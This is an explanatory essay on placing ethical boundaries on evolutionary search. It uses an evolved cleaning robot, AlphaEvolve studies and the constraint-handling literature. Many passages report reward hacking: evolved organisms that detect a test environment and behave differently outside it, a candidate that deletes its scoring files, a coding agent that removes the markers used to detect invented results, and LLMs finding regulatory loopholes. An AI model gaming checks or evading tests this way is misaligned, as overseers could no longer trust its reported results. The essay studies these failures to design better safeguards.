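# Keeping evolutionary processes within ethical boundaries without losing their ability to adapt

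## What evolutionary search is and why ethical boundaries are hard to place on it

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by trial, selection and copying. A program makes many candidates, such as designs, robot controllers, software or whole AI models. It gives each one a score, called its fitness, discards most of the low scorers and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. It then scores the copies and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers use the method when they can recognise a good result but do not know how to build one.

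An ethical boundary is a moral requirement that neither the candidates nor the search may breach, even to gain fitness. A candidate or act that breaches it is a violation, and the candidates that respect it make up the permitted region. Placing such a boundary on an evolutionary search is an open problem. The search is useful because it finds solutions that nobody specified, but this also means that nobody can guarantee in advance that those solutions will respect the boundary.

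### Evolution as an algorithm

Evolution needs variation, selection and heredity, and all three can run on a computer. Suppose a company wants a controller for a cleaning robot. The controller is a small neural network: it takes in readings from the robot's bumper, distance sensor and dirt sensor, combines them using 200 adjustable numbers called weights, and puts out a speed for each wheel. A candidate is one list of 200 weights. The search might run like this:

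1. It fills 100 lists with random numbers.
2. A simulator lets each controller drive a virtual robot around a virtual flat for ten minutes. Fitness is the amount of dirt collected.
3. The search keeps the 20 best lists and deletes the other 80 (selection).
4. It makes five copies of each surviving list and adds a small random amount to a few weights in each copy (variation). The rule that makes new candidates from old ones is the variation operator. This one is a mutation; a recombination would splice two lists together.
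5. It returns to step 2 with the new 100 lists.

Copying provides heredity because each new list keeps most of its parent's weights, and with them most of what made the parent a good cleaner. Without heredity, every round would be a new set of guesses. After several hundred rounds, the robot may follow walls and slow down over dirty patches, though nobody programmed it to do either.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a coding agent that runs the same cycle on computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. The generator, a large language model, writes modified versions of some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it. The higher-scoring programs become the next parents. The language model draws on the parent program's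 logic and the user's written advice, so the mutations are not blind. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

### Why nobody can read the rules off an evolved network

The company ends up with a list of 200 numbers. Such a system is called "sub-symbolic" because it works through quantities that do not individually stand for anything a person could name. A symbolic controller might contain the line "if a person is within 30 centimetres, stop the brush". A reviewer can read that line and perhaps prove that the program always obeys it. If the evolved network also stops for people, that behaviour is spread across many weights that also help it steer along walls and towards dirt, so a reviewer has no single line to check.

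The behaviour is also "emergent", meaning that it arises from how the weights interact with one another and how the robot interacts with the room, not from any single part. The same 200 weights may produce careful driving in one flat and collisions in another, so even a complete understanding of the network would not be enough to predict whether the robot will drive safely in a given flat.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that symbolic systems can draw on a long history of program verification, whereas checks on purely learned systems give probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions. For example, a tester might find that a home robot stopped in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated encounters with a person, but that rate applies to real homes only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

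Evolved code is a partial exception, because programmers can read AlphaEvolve's candidates. But Georgiev and colleagues mostly used the system to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, and they found those programs hard to interpret. They could still analyse the resulting object on its own, whereas no single check can cover a robot's behaviour in every future home.

### What adaptiveness consists of

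It would be easy to design an ethical boundary that made an evolutionary search useless by removing its adaptiveness, which is its capacity to keep finding new and better solutions, including when conditions change. The four parts of adaptiveness are improvement, novelty, evolvability and response to change, and a search can have some of them without the others.

Improvement is a rise in fitness, while novelty is the appearance of a different kind of solution, such as a controller that sweeps in rows instead of wandering at random. One occurs without the other more often than one would guess from final scores. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems on 16 tasks and used a language model to label every edit with one or more of nine types. The most common type was tuning numerical settings.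 Changes to program structure were among the edits most likely to raise the score, but the systems spent less effort on them. About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

Some of the improvement also came from overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the competitive programming tasks on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, a system gained on the public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden one. Anyone who judges how much an ethical boundary hinders the search by best fitness alone could therefore miss a serious loss of novelty, or mistake a reduction in overfitting for a loss of performance.

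Evolvability is the tendency of a candidate's offspring to include useful new variants. Two robot controllers can collect the same amount of dirt but differ in evolvability. In one, a separate group of weights handles turning, so a mutation can change how the robot turns and leave everything else intact. In the other, every weight affects every behaviour, so almost any mutation makes the robot drive into a wall. Deleting the first would set the search back far more, even though their fitness is equal. Variety in the source of new candidates also matters. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, and they suspect that the weaker model's odd suggestions added useful variance.

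Adapting means responding to changes, such as a new carpet in the flat or a new dog in the family. Selection can redirect an evolved population quickly. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, cite the breeding of tame foxes in only 30 generations. They contrast this with the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were brought in to solve. Moral standards also change. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) argues that a system with a fixed base of explicit ethical knowledge cannot adapt to an unfamiliar situation or to a shift in what society accepts.

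### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid routes to machine morality

That last point belongs to an older debate about how to make machines behave morally. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, which *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) defines. In a top-down approach, an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, defines the control architecture that evaluates each course of action. In a bottom-up approach, the designer builds an environment in which an agent explores, learns and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, and evolution is one model for doing this. Hybrid approaches combine the two. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) matches top-down approaches with symbolic, logic-based AI and bottom-up approaches with statistical and learning methods,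 so the difficulty of reading a network arises mainly in bottom-up approaches.

Top-down ethics has its own problems. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) notes that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that nobody can compute the limitless consequences of an act. Engineers may prefer to treat ethics as a set of constraints, either hard (never to be broken) or soft (which can be stretched somewhat to serve other goals). Allen and colleagues call the result "bounded morality," in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers foresaw. This condition is hard for an evolutionary search to meet because the search is meant to produce what its designers did not foresee.

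The bottom-up approach lacks a target. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe "the survival of the 'most moral'" to a computer. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, repeats an earlier worry that bottom-up systems have no pre-set safeguards. Drawing on David Hume, he also argues that such agents' apparent moral judgements have no proper basis, because the agents learn only from facts about their surroundings and facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen.

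This has some force as an objection to genuine moral judgement. It matters less for the cleaning robot, because the company requires only that it not run over a child's hand. Allen and colleagues likewise set aside the question of real moral agency and ask how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. But a version of Hume's point still applies in practice, because a search left to itself only finds behaviour that raises fitness, and people have to specify what is off limits. Most attempts to bound an evolutionary search are therefore hybrids of evolved behaviour and limits set by people. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) identifies the difficulty of hybrids as combining the features of both approaches appropriately.

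### The problem stated exactly

The designer of an evolutionary search sets its conditions but does not choose its products. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to a regulator of an economy, or to an organisation that allocates research funds. An AlphaEvolve user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, and the system develops the program from there. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem, but finding the right conditions can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions.

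Let *P* be the permitted region, *f* the fitness, and *V(x)* the set of variants that the variation operator can make from a candidate *x*. The search reaches a good solution through a chain of candidates *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, in which each new candidate belongs to *V* of the previous one and is fit enough to survive selection. The designer has no perfect test for membership of *P*, only a check that passes some set of candidates *C*, and the ethical difficulty arises where *C* and *P* differ.

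If *C* is too loose, it includes some violations. When a violation raises *f*, the violators leave more copies, and the candidates that the check wrongly passes become more common in the population. Even if the check wrongly passes only one random controller in ten thousand, most of the controllers alive at the end of a run may be violators. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in mathematics and called it a "cheating phenomenon". When an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found constructions that exploited the gaps between them. Researchers call the general pattern reward hacking.

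If *C* is too tight, the search can miss an excellent, harmless controller *x*\* that lies in both *P* and *C*, because every chain leading to it passes through some candidate that the check rejects. For example, a controller that steers a robot smoothly around a sleeping cat might descend from one that found its way by brushing against chair legs. A rule that deletes any controller at its first contact with anything would delete that ancestor, and the careful descendant would never evolve.

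Some evidence suggests that hard cut-offs slow a search down. One problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied with AlphaEvolve was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score counts the touching cylinders and gives minus infinity to any illegal arrangement. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders gave faster and better results. This comparison is only suggestive, because the new score changed both how AlphaEvolve rewarded near misses and how it treated illegal arrangements. Restriction also does not always hurt. The same team got more general solutions when they showed AlphaEvolve less data, though this limited the information it had, not the candidates it could keep.

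Loosening a given check lets in more violations, while tightening it cuts off more chains of intermediate candidates. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies pursuing a technology. One lets scientists study and publish anything, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may work on and share, which greatly slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know whether this tension can be resolved. A designer can ease it without simply loosening or tightening the check, by making the check more accurate, using a variation operator that opens other chains, or running the risky intermediate candidates only where they cannot hurt anyone.

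### Three levels at which intentions go astray

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which the search can produce something other than what the designer wants.

The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, and it implicitly includes safety. The company wants clean floors without broken vases, frightened pets or injured children, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

Explicit incentives are the pressures that the algorithm actually applies. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robotic vacuum rewarded for the dirt it collects in ten minutes, which satisfies that incentive perfectly by puncturing its own bag and collecting the same dirt forever. In ordinary optimisation, the incentive is at least a direct translation of the goal. In open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing novel things without a fixed final goal, the incentive may be only a guess about which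 pressures will lead somewhere good. Biological evolution produced human intelligence along one branch, although its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence.

Agent incentives are the goals that an evolved agent in effect pursues, and they appear when the agent can learn. Hunger encouraged our ancestors to eat enough, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Similarly, a robot that keeps learning in the customer's home might have evolved a drive towards dark specks on the floor because dark specks in the simulator were always dirt. In a real home, some of them are beetles or hearing aids. A controller that learns nothing after release has no separate agent incentives in this sense, although it too can fail in a home unlike the simulated one.

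Ecoffet and colleagues are not sure that the designer should force all three levels to coincide. Much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, exists because humans stopped serving the explicit incentive of reproduction, so a gap between levels can be a good thing. The orthogonality thesis, however, holds that an agent's ability to pursue goals is independent of which goals it pursues. If the thesis is right, a very capable evolved agent could remain attached to something trivial or harmful. The human case is also a single example, and humans judge it by their own values. It shows that a gap between levels can turn out well, but not how a designer could make it do so.

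### Where such search is in use, and where a boundary can go

These questions now concern working products. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the AlphaEvolve system had become a regular tool in designing Google's next AI chips, had helped raise the share of cases in which a power-grid model found a feasible solution from 14 to over 88 per cent, and had improved a logistics company's routes by 10.4 per cent. By July every Google Cloud customer could use it (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, is a coding agent that evolves by rewriting its own code and keeping an archive of the variants. It belongs to a wider class of self-evolving agents, which change their own model, memory, tools or workflow based on experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving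 LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for belonging to this class: a fitness signal must guide the changes, the changes must last beyond the current session, and the agent must decide when and what to change without human approval at each step. An agent that merely stores every conversation fails the first condition. Unintended drift into harmful behaviour in a self-evolving agent is called misevolution.

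Lin and colleagues divide the life of a self-evolving agent into five stages: bootstrap, propose, evaluate, commit and serve. With small adjustments, these stages also fit the cleaning robot, and they are the points at which a designer can enforce a boundary.

| Point in the cycle | What the designer can do there |
|---|---|
| Setting up | State in measurable terms what counts as harm; start from a controller that already stops for people |
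| Making variants | Use a variation operator that cannot alter the stopping behaviour |
| Before evaluation | Predict which new controllers are dangerous and refuse to run them |
| During evaluation | Run controllers in a simulator or a padded room, with an emergency stop |
| Selection | Reject controllers that caused harm, or lower their fitness |
| Copying | Admit only controllers that pass the check to the archive of future parents; limit who can make copies |
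| Release and use | Inspect the chosen controller, monitor it in homes, recall it, and revise the boundary when conditions change |

AlphaEvolve already filters programs at the copying stage. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. A moral check could be added at the same stage, although it is usually much easier to test whether a program computes the right answer than whether a robot treats people acceptably.

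Where to place the boundary depends mainly on when the harm occurs. If a bad controller does damage only after the company sells it, a filter at selection or copying is early enough. If the trial itself can injure someone, that filter is too late, and the search has to find good candidates without ever running the catastrophic ones. Ecoffet and colleagues call this selective discovery. They leave open how often it is possible and how many resources it would take to guarantee a given level of confidence.

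## Stating an ethical boundary that a search can use

An evolutionary search compares numbers, so the sentence "do not harm bystanders" has no effect on it until someone turns the sentence into a measurement. The company with the cleaning robot has to settle who counts as a bystander, what counts as harm, how and in which situations to measure it, and how much is too much. Suppose it decides that a bystander is any person in the flat, including a child lying on the floor, and that harm means pressing on a body with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre bottle of water. The simulator puts each controller *x* through 500 encounters with virtual people and records the greatest force in any of them, *H(x)*. The boundary function is then *g(x) = H(x) − 10*, and with *f(x)* as the dirt collected, the company's task has a standard form:

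maximise *f(x)* subject to *g(x)* ≤ 0.

Each of those decisions changes which controllers pass. If the company used the average force instead of the greatest, a controller could crush one hand and still pass because its other 499 encounters were gentle. A check on force alone would also pass a controller that trips people, because someone who falls over a robot may hardly press on it. The company therefore needs a second function, *g*₂, for tripping, and a controller must satisfy both, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on the other. The formula now exactly defines the set *C* of candidates that pass the check, but it is only the company's best attempt to describe the permitted region *P*, which still has no exact definition.

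### Strict limits and weighted costs

Many engineers would instead subtract the harm from the fitness and maximise *f(x) − c·g(x)*, where the weight *c* sets how much dirt makes up for one unit of harm. This gives a single score, which any search can use.

A strict limit and a weighted penalty can lead to different winners. Suppose the company allows at most one knock against the furniture per run, and the search has found three controllers. Controller A collects 60 grams of dirt with no knocks, B collects 75 grams with one knock, and C collects 100 grams with two. The strict limit rules out C, so B wins. With a weighted penalty, B never wins. If each knock subtracts less than 20 grams from the score, C scores highest, and if it subtracts more than 20 grams, A does.

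*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the same point with a smooth example. The task is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is *x* = arcsin ε. The weighted version minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. For every *c* below 1 its answer is π/2, which breaks the limit, and for every *c* above 1 its answer is 0, which stays below the limit but gives the worst possible performance. A weighted sum can reach only trade-offs where the curve of possible results bulges outwards, not those in a dent. The paper is about deep learning, but the result concerns where the best score lies, so it applies to an evolving population too. The middling controller may survive in the population for a while, but the weighted score will always rank another one above it.

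Their other objections are practical. Engineers have to find by trial and error the weight that produces the level they want. In one case, cutting a network to half its parameters took seven full training runs, which a constrained method can do in one. A weight also makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. An inspector can check a limit of "no more than 10 newtons", and raising it to 15 is a visible decision, whereas lowering *c* looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues would still use weights for negotiable preferences, such as a quieter motor. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

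Even with a strict limit, the company must still decide how the search should treat controllers that violate it. The company can refuse to sell any controller that exceeds 10 newtons and still let a few such controllers breed inside the simulator.

### Side constraints and the weighing of harms

Moral philosophers disagree about the same choice. Robert Nozick held that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a sheriff who could prevent a greater harm by violating an innocent person's rights. A utilitarian can reply that such violations rarely produce the most good, but are right in the extreme cases where they do. Nozick held that the sheriff may not violate the person's rights, and he denied that rights come from a goal such as minimising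 innocent deaths. Other notes from Pomona College stress that if rights did come from such a goal, this prohibition would be irrational.

*Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005) describes a position between the two, a consequentialist reading of rights in which the aim is to minimise violations. Rights carry serious weight on this reading but are not absolute, because one violation can be justified if it prevents several.

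All three positions have a counterpart in the search. A side constraint corresponds to *g(x)* ≤ 0, and the utilitarian's weighing corresponds to *f(x) − c·g(x)*. Minimising violations makes total harm the objective. The difference would matter if the company considered testing half-evolved controllers in real homes without telling the families. A few people might get hurt, but the data might prevent hundreds of injuries later. The company could approve the trial if it aimed to minimise violations, but not if it treated the families' rights as side constraints.

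The match with Nozick is imperfect, because harm from a robot is a matter of risk. Any robot that moves has some chance of hurting someone, so a limit of zero risk would permit only a robot that never leaves its dock. The company has to choose a level above zero by weighing injuries against clean floors. A strict limit therefore still involves weighing, but people do it once, before the search begins, and record the result. A weighted cost would instead let every new controller cause a little more harm if it picked up a little more dirt.

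### What the boundary can apply to

The force limit applies to behaviour, but a boundary can also cover a candidate's design, its effects on others, or how the search is run.

Design is the easiest to check, because nobody has to run the candidate. The company could cap the motor's speed or forbid sharp edges. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, includes a case where a design limit was missing. An evolved optical system outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Design checks are less useful for the robot's controller, because it is hard to tell from a list of 200 weights how the robot will drive.

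Behaviour reveals more, but a limit on behaviour can be met without achieving its purpose. In another account, researchers capped the processor time that evolved programs could use, and the search produced programs that stayed under the cap by sleeping forever and did no work. Effects, such as a bruise or a broken vase, are closest to what matters morally, but they are the hardest to measure because they depend on the surroundings as well as the behaviour.

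The search process needs its own limits because a candidate can do damage during testing. The same collection describes an attempt to evolve repairs for faulty software. Fitness measured how close a program's output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The researchers needed a rule about what a candidate may access while it runs, since a limit on each program's output would not have prevented the deletion.

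### Harm that the fitness function leaves out

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, also uses an evolved cleaning robot as his example and distinguishes two ways a fitness function can be incomplete. The first is that it can omit negative side effects. For example, a fitness function may correctly describe the goal of reaching a destination but leave out the damage when the robot knocks over an expensive vase on the way.

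Someone could add a term for vases, but they would also need terms for laptops, sleeping cats and everything else a person would know to avoid. Lehman thinks listing every such case in advance is often unrealistic and at best tedious. People bring a lot of background knowledge to the word "clean", and nobody knows how to write all of it down.

He also notes that researchers seldom meet the problem, because their simulated worlds contain only walls and the objects that the task requires. Nothing in such a world can break, so even the clumsiest controller causes zero damage and passes the boundary test. The company therefore has to furnish its virtual flat as carefully as it writes the formula, because the test also can't detect damage to fragile objects that are missing from the flat.

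### Reward hacking

The second failure is reward hacking, in which the system earns a high score without achieving the goal itself. Lehman's robot is scored for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes to clean, much like the vacuum that punctures its own bag.

The best-known case is from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over, without needing legs, and some somersaulted as they landed to keep moving. Sims had to let each creature settle before he began measuring its movement. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah later had a similar problem when he bred creatures to jump. He scored the greatest height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced tall towers that stood still. His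 first fix was to score the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, but some creatures then raised their scores almost tenfold by growing a heavy head on a long pole and toppling over, so that the foot swung into the air.

Evolution can exploit a boundary test as easily as a fitness function. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. At every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria made the inputs random, but the organisms then evolved to perform the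 tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line in the real environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The organisms did not need to know about the test for this to happen. Deletion removed the variants that were fast during the test and left those that were fast only elsewhere. The company's 500 encounters would select controllers in the same way. If every virtual person stands still in the middle of the room, a controller that is gentle only with people who stand still will pass.

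Such failures continue in systems that use language models to write the variants. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for shrinking the working memory that a language model builds up as it reads a long prompt. Each rule had to discard a fixed share of the memory, and its fitness was the model's accuracy afterwards. This has the form "maximise *f* subject to *g* ≤ 0", with *g* as the memory kept minus the memory allowed, but the evaluator measured only *f*. In two of four runs, the search produced a program that lacked the few characters of code needed to cut the memory to the allowed size. Each kept the entire memory and scored 95.6, the same as no compression. The team repaired both programs and retested them at a harsher compression level, where they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

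The remedy was to check the memory limit before scoring and to treat a breach as invalid output instead of low quality. The strict constraint is needed here too, because a program that keeps everything will always be accurate and might still rank first after a deduction. In a longer run, the same flaw appeared in a part of the program that a comment marked as off limits. Nothing enforced the comment, and the standard instructions to the language model making the edits did not mention it.

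The loose check also led the search to discard a legitimate program. That program had scored 90.7 earlier in the run, close to the team's best, but the search dropped it after the cheat took the lead. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheat of this kind can make the rest of a search meaningless. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a program that proposes the centres of circles while a fixed checker rejects malformed proposals and computes the radius. As long as the checker is correct, the proposing code can use any method. A tighter boundary therefore does not always make a search less adaptive, and it can preserve adaptiveness when cheats would otherwise take over the population.

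Rules in ordinary language have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and rewarded language models for plans that scored well in a simulation of the older rules. They did not ask for loopholes, but a population search that crossed and mutated plans rediscovered loopholes matching 53 per cent of the amendments. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, reached 61 per cent. One plan for cheap air travel had passengers book a longer route, skip part of it and carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase travelled on without them. This plan conflicted with nine of the ten amendments that airlines had made.

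Liu's team then multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but found almost as many in the end. A heavier penalty lowers the score for listed harms but has no effect on harms that the list omits. These results come from simulations in which language models did both the scoring and the matching, though the matching agreed with human verdicts on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. They are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs in real life.

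In practice, people learn what they meant to ask for by seeing a search get it wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. An AI critic checked each set-up for known kinds of cheating before the run, but reward hacks were still common. One program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. The mathematicians learned to start with short runs, look at the results, restate the objective and start again. This works well for mathematics, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but a failed attempt near people can injure someone.

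### Four remedies and how a search gets round them

Lehman surveys several ways to cover harms that nobody listed, one of which is to penalise any change to the environment. The simulator compares the flat before and after, and penalises the controller for everything that moved or broke. The company no longer has to think of vases in particular, and it could set larger penalties for changes that nobody can undo. But cleaning is itself a change. If every change is penalised, the best controller may be one that stays in its dock, and if dirt is exempt, the company must define dirt in a way that excludes a dropped earring. The comparison also wouldn't detect that a child had been frightened, because nothing in the flat would have moved.

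Another approach is satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough instead of pushing for the maximum. The idea is that side effects often come from extreme optimisation, so a controller that gains nothing beyond 80 grams of dirt has no reason to shove a plant aside for the last two. The company gives up some improvement and gets little protection against reward hacking, because cheating is often the easier route to a good score. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewarded coding agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they had never run. One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers used to detect invented results, while an agent that made real progress scored 1.67. A search that stops at the first good-enough candidate may well select one that cheats.

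A third remedy is interactive evolution, in which a person looks at the candidates and chooses which ones breed, so nobody has to write down what makes a controller acceptable. But the person would tire, because watching 100 controllers for ten minutes apiece in each of 300 rounds would take 5,000 hours. The company could share the work among many people, or shrink the population and lose variety. Shorter viewings would save time but make the viewer easier to fool. Lehman points out that a robot bred for approval after a quick glance might hide the mess under a rug.

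When people tire of judging controllers, the usual solution is to train a model on a few thousand of their verdicts and let it judge the rest. The boundary test is then a learned function, which the search can exploit like any other. The model is most reliable on controllers that resemble the ones people judged, but selection keeps moving the population towards new ones. Lehman recalls an experiment in which a single evolutionary run produced a varied set of images that reliably fooled an image-recognition network. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit the unreliable answers of cheap language models.

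A more capable judge may help. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that has passed evaluation and bars any it suspects of cheating from becoming parents. This suits readable programs better than lists of weights. But when Liu and colleagues asked a model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes. An independent inspector might do better than a model reviewing itself, but the figure is low enough that the company should not rely on a learned judge alone. Lehman suggests a more modest use, with the model picking the candidates that most merit expensive human review. The company would then keep fixed checks for whatever it can measure and have its people review the controllers the model is least certain about.

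### The robot's written test, and what it leaves out

After these failures, the company rewrites the fitness function and the boundary. Fitness now depends on how little dirt is left in the flat at the end of the run, including under the rugs, so a robot gains nothing by making messes or hiding them. The boundary has several parts.

| What it covers | Test | If a controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Top speed of 0.3 metres per second | Invalid, no score |
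| Behaviour | At most 10 newtons on any person, in 500 encounters redrawn at random each round and in every ordinary cleaning run | Invalid, no score |
| Effects on others | Nobody trips and nothing breaks in a fully furnished flat | Invalid, no score |
| Minor effects | Knocks against furniture, noise | Weighted cost |
| Conduct of the search | No access to the scoring files; no trials in real homes without consent | The run stops |

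The force limit covers ordinary cleaning runs because of Ofria's organisms, which passed a separate test and behaved differently outside it.

This is a much better test than "at most 10 newtons", but a controller could pass it and still follow a frightened toddler from room to room, or park across a doorway while someone with a walking frame waits to get through. The company can add a check for each case once somebody has thought of it or complained.

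Other gaps come from people's value judgments rather than from measurement. People chose the figure of 10 newtons and decided that noise is negotiable and bruises are not. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) observe that engineers tend to build in the values of a machine's main users, partly because people trust machines that agree with them. A bystander is usually not the user, and the robot's buyer may be happy with a noise level that keeps the neighbour downstairs awake.

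Asking a wider public would help with that, but Kenward and Sinclair argue that writing today's consensus into machines can freeze it, much as old employment laws have outlived the master-servant relations they governed. If engineers write in more progressive values instead, they impose their own outlook without the democratic legitimacy a consensus can have. Kenward and Sinclair are discussing machines that represent moral values internally, which a vacuum cleaner with a force limit hardly does. But whoever writes the vacuum cleaner's boundary function still has to choose between current consensus and more progressive values, and may later have to revise that choice.

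## Dealing with candidates that cross the boundary

The company's written test gives no score to a controller that presses too hard, so in effect the company deletes every violator as soon as the search finds it. The company could instead let some violators breed, without ever selling them, in case a gentler and better controller descends from one.

The company has this choice only because candidates that break the force limit do no damage when the search tests them. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) distinguishes ordinary constraints from safety constraints. A candidate that breaks an ordinary constraint may be useless, but testing it does no serious harm. Breaking a safety constraint causes an irreversible loss, such as an injury, so the search can allow few such trials or none. The force limit is an ordinary constraint as long as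 the controllers press only on simulated hands, and the methods below all assume that they do.

### Rejection and penalties in a small example

Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a mutation moves one step up or down. Each candidate's fitness equals its number, except that 6 has a fitness of 12. Candidates 4, 5 and 6 cross the boundary.

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
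|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Forbidden | | | | | yes | yes | yes | | | | |

The best permitted candidate is 10. Candidate 6 crosses the boundary and scores higher for it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the search holds one candidate at a time and moves to a mutant only if the mutant scores higher.

Outright rejection, also called the death penalty, deletes any forbidden mutant and draws another. Starting from 0, the search climbs to 3. From there it can produce only 2, which scores less, and 4, which it deletes, so it never leaves 3. Although 10 is allowed, the search can't reach it in single steps without passing through the forbidden stretch.

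A static penalty keeps violators in the population but subtracts a fixed amount *c* from their fitness. The search moves from 3 to 4 only if 4 − *c* is greater than 3, so *c* must be below 1. But 10 outscores 6 only if 12 − *c* is less than 10, which requires *c* to be above 2, so no fixed penalty meets both conditions. With a penalty of 0.5, the search passes through 4 and 5 to 6 and stays there, and with a penalty of 3 it never leaves 3. Scaling the penalty to the size of the violation doesn't help, because 4 and 6 are each one step from the nearest permitted number and would lose the same amount.

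*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) describes a similar dilemma in designing a cheap welded beam within limits on stress and bending. Deb ran the search 50 times at each of several penalty weights. At the lowest weight, 13 of the 50 runs found no permitted beam in about 40,000 evaluations. At higher weights every run found one, but the final beam was usually more than 50 per cent worse than the best known design. The first permitted beam had such an advantage over its forbidden rivals that its descendants took over the population before the search found any others.

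A dynamic penalty changes on a schedule, usually starting low and rising. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 takes the search to 6. If the penalty then rises above 5, the search moves on to 7, which now outscores 6, and climbs to 10. Both the size and the timing of the rise matter. A rise to 3 would make 10 outscore 6, but 7 would still score less than 6, so the search would stay at 6. If the penalty rose while the search was still at 4, the search might fall back to 3 and stay there.

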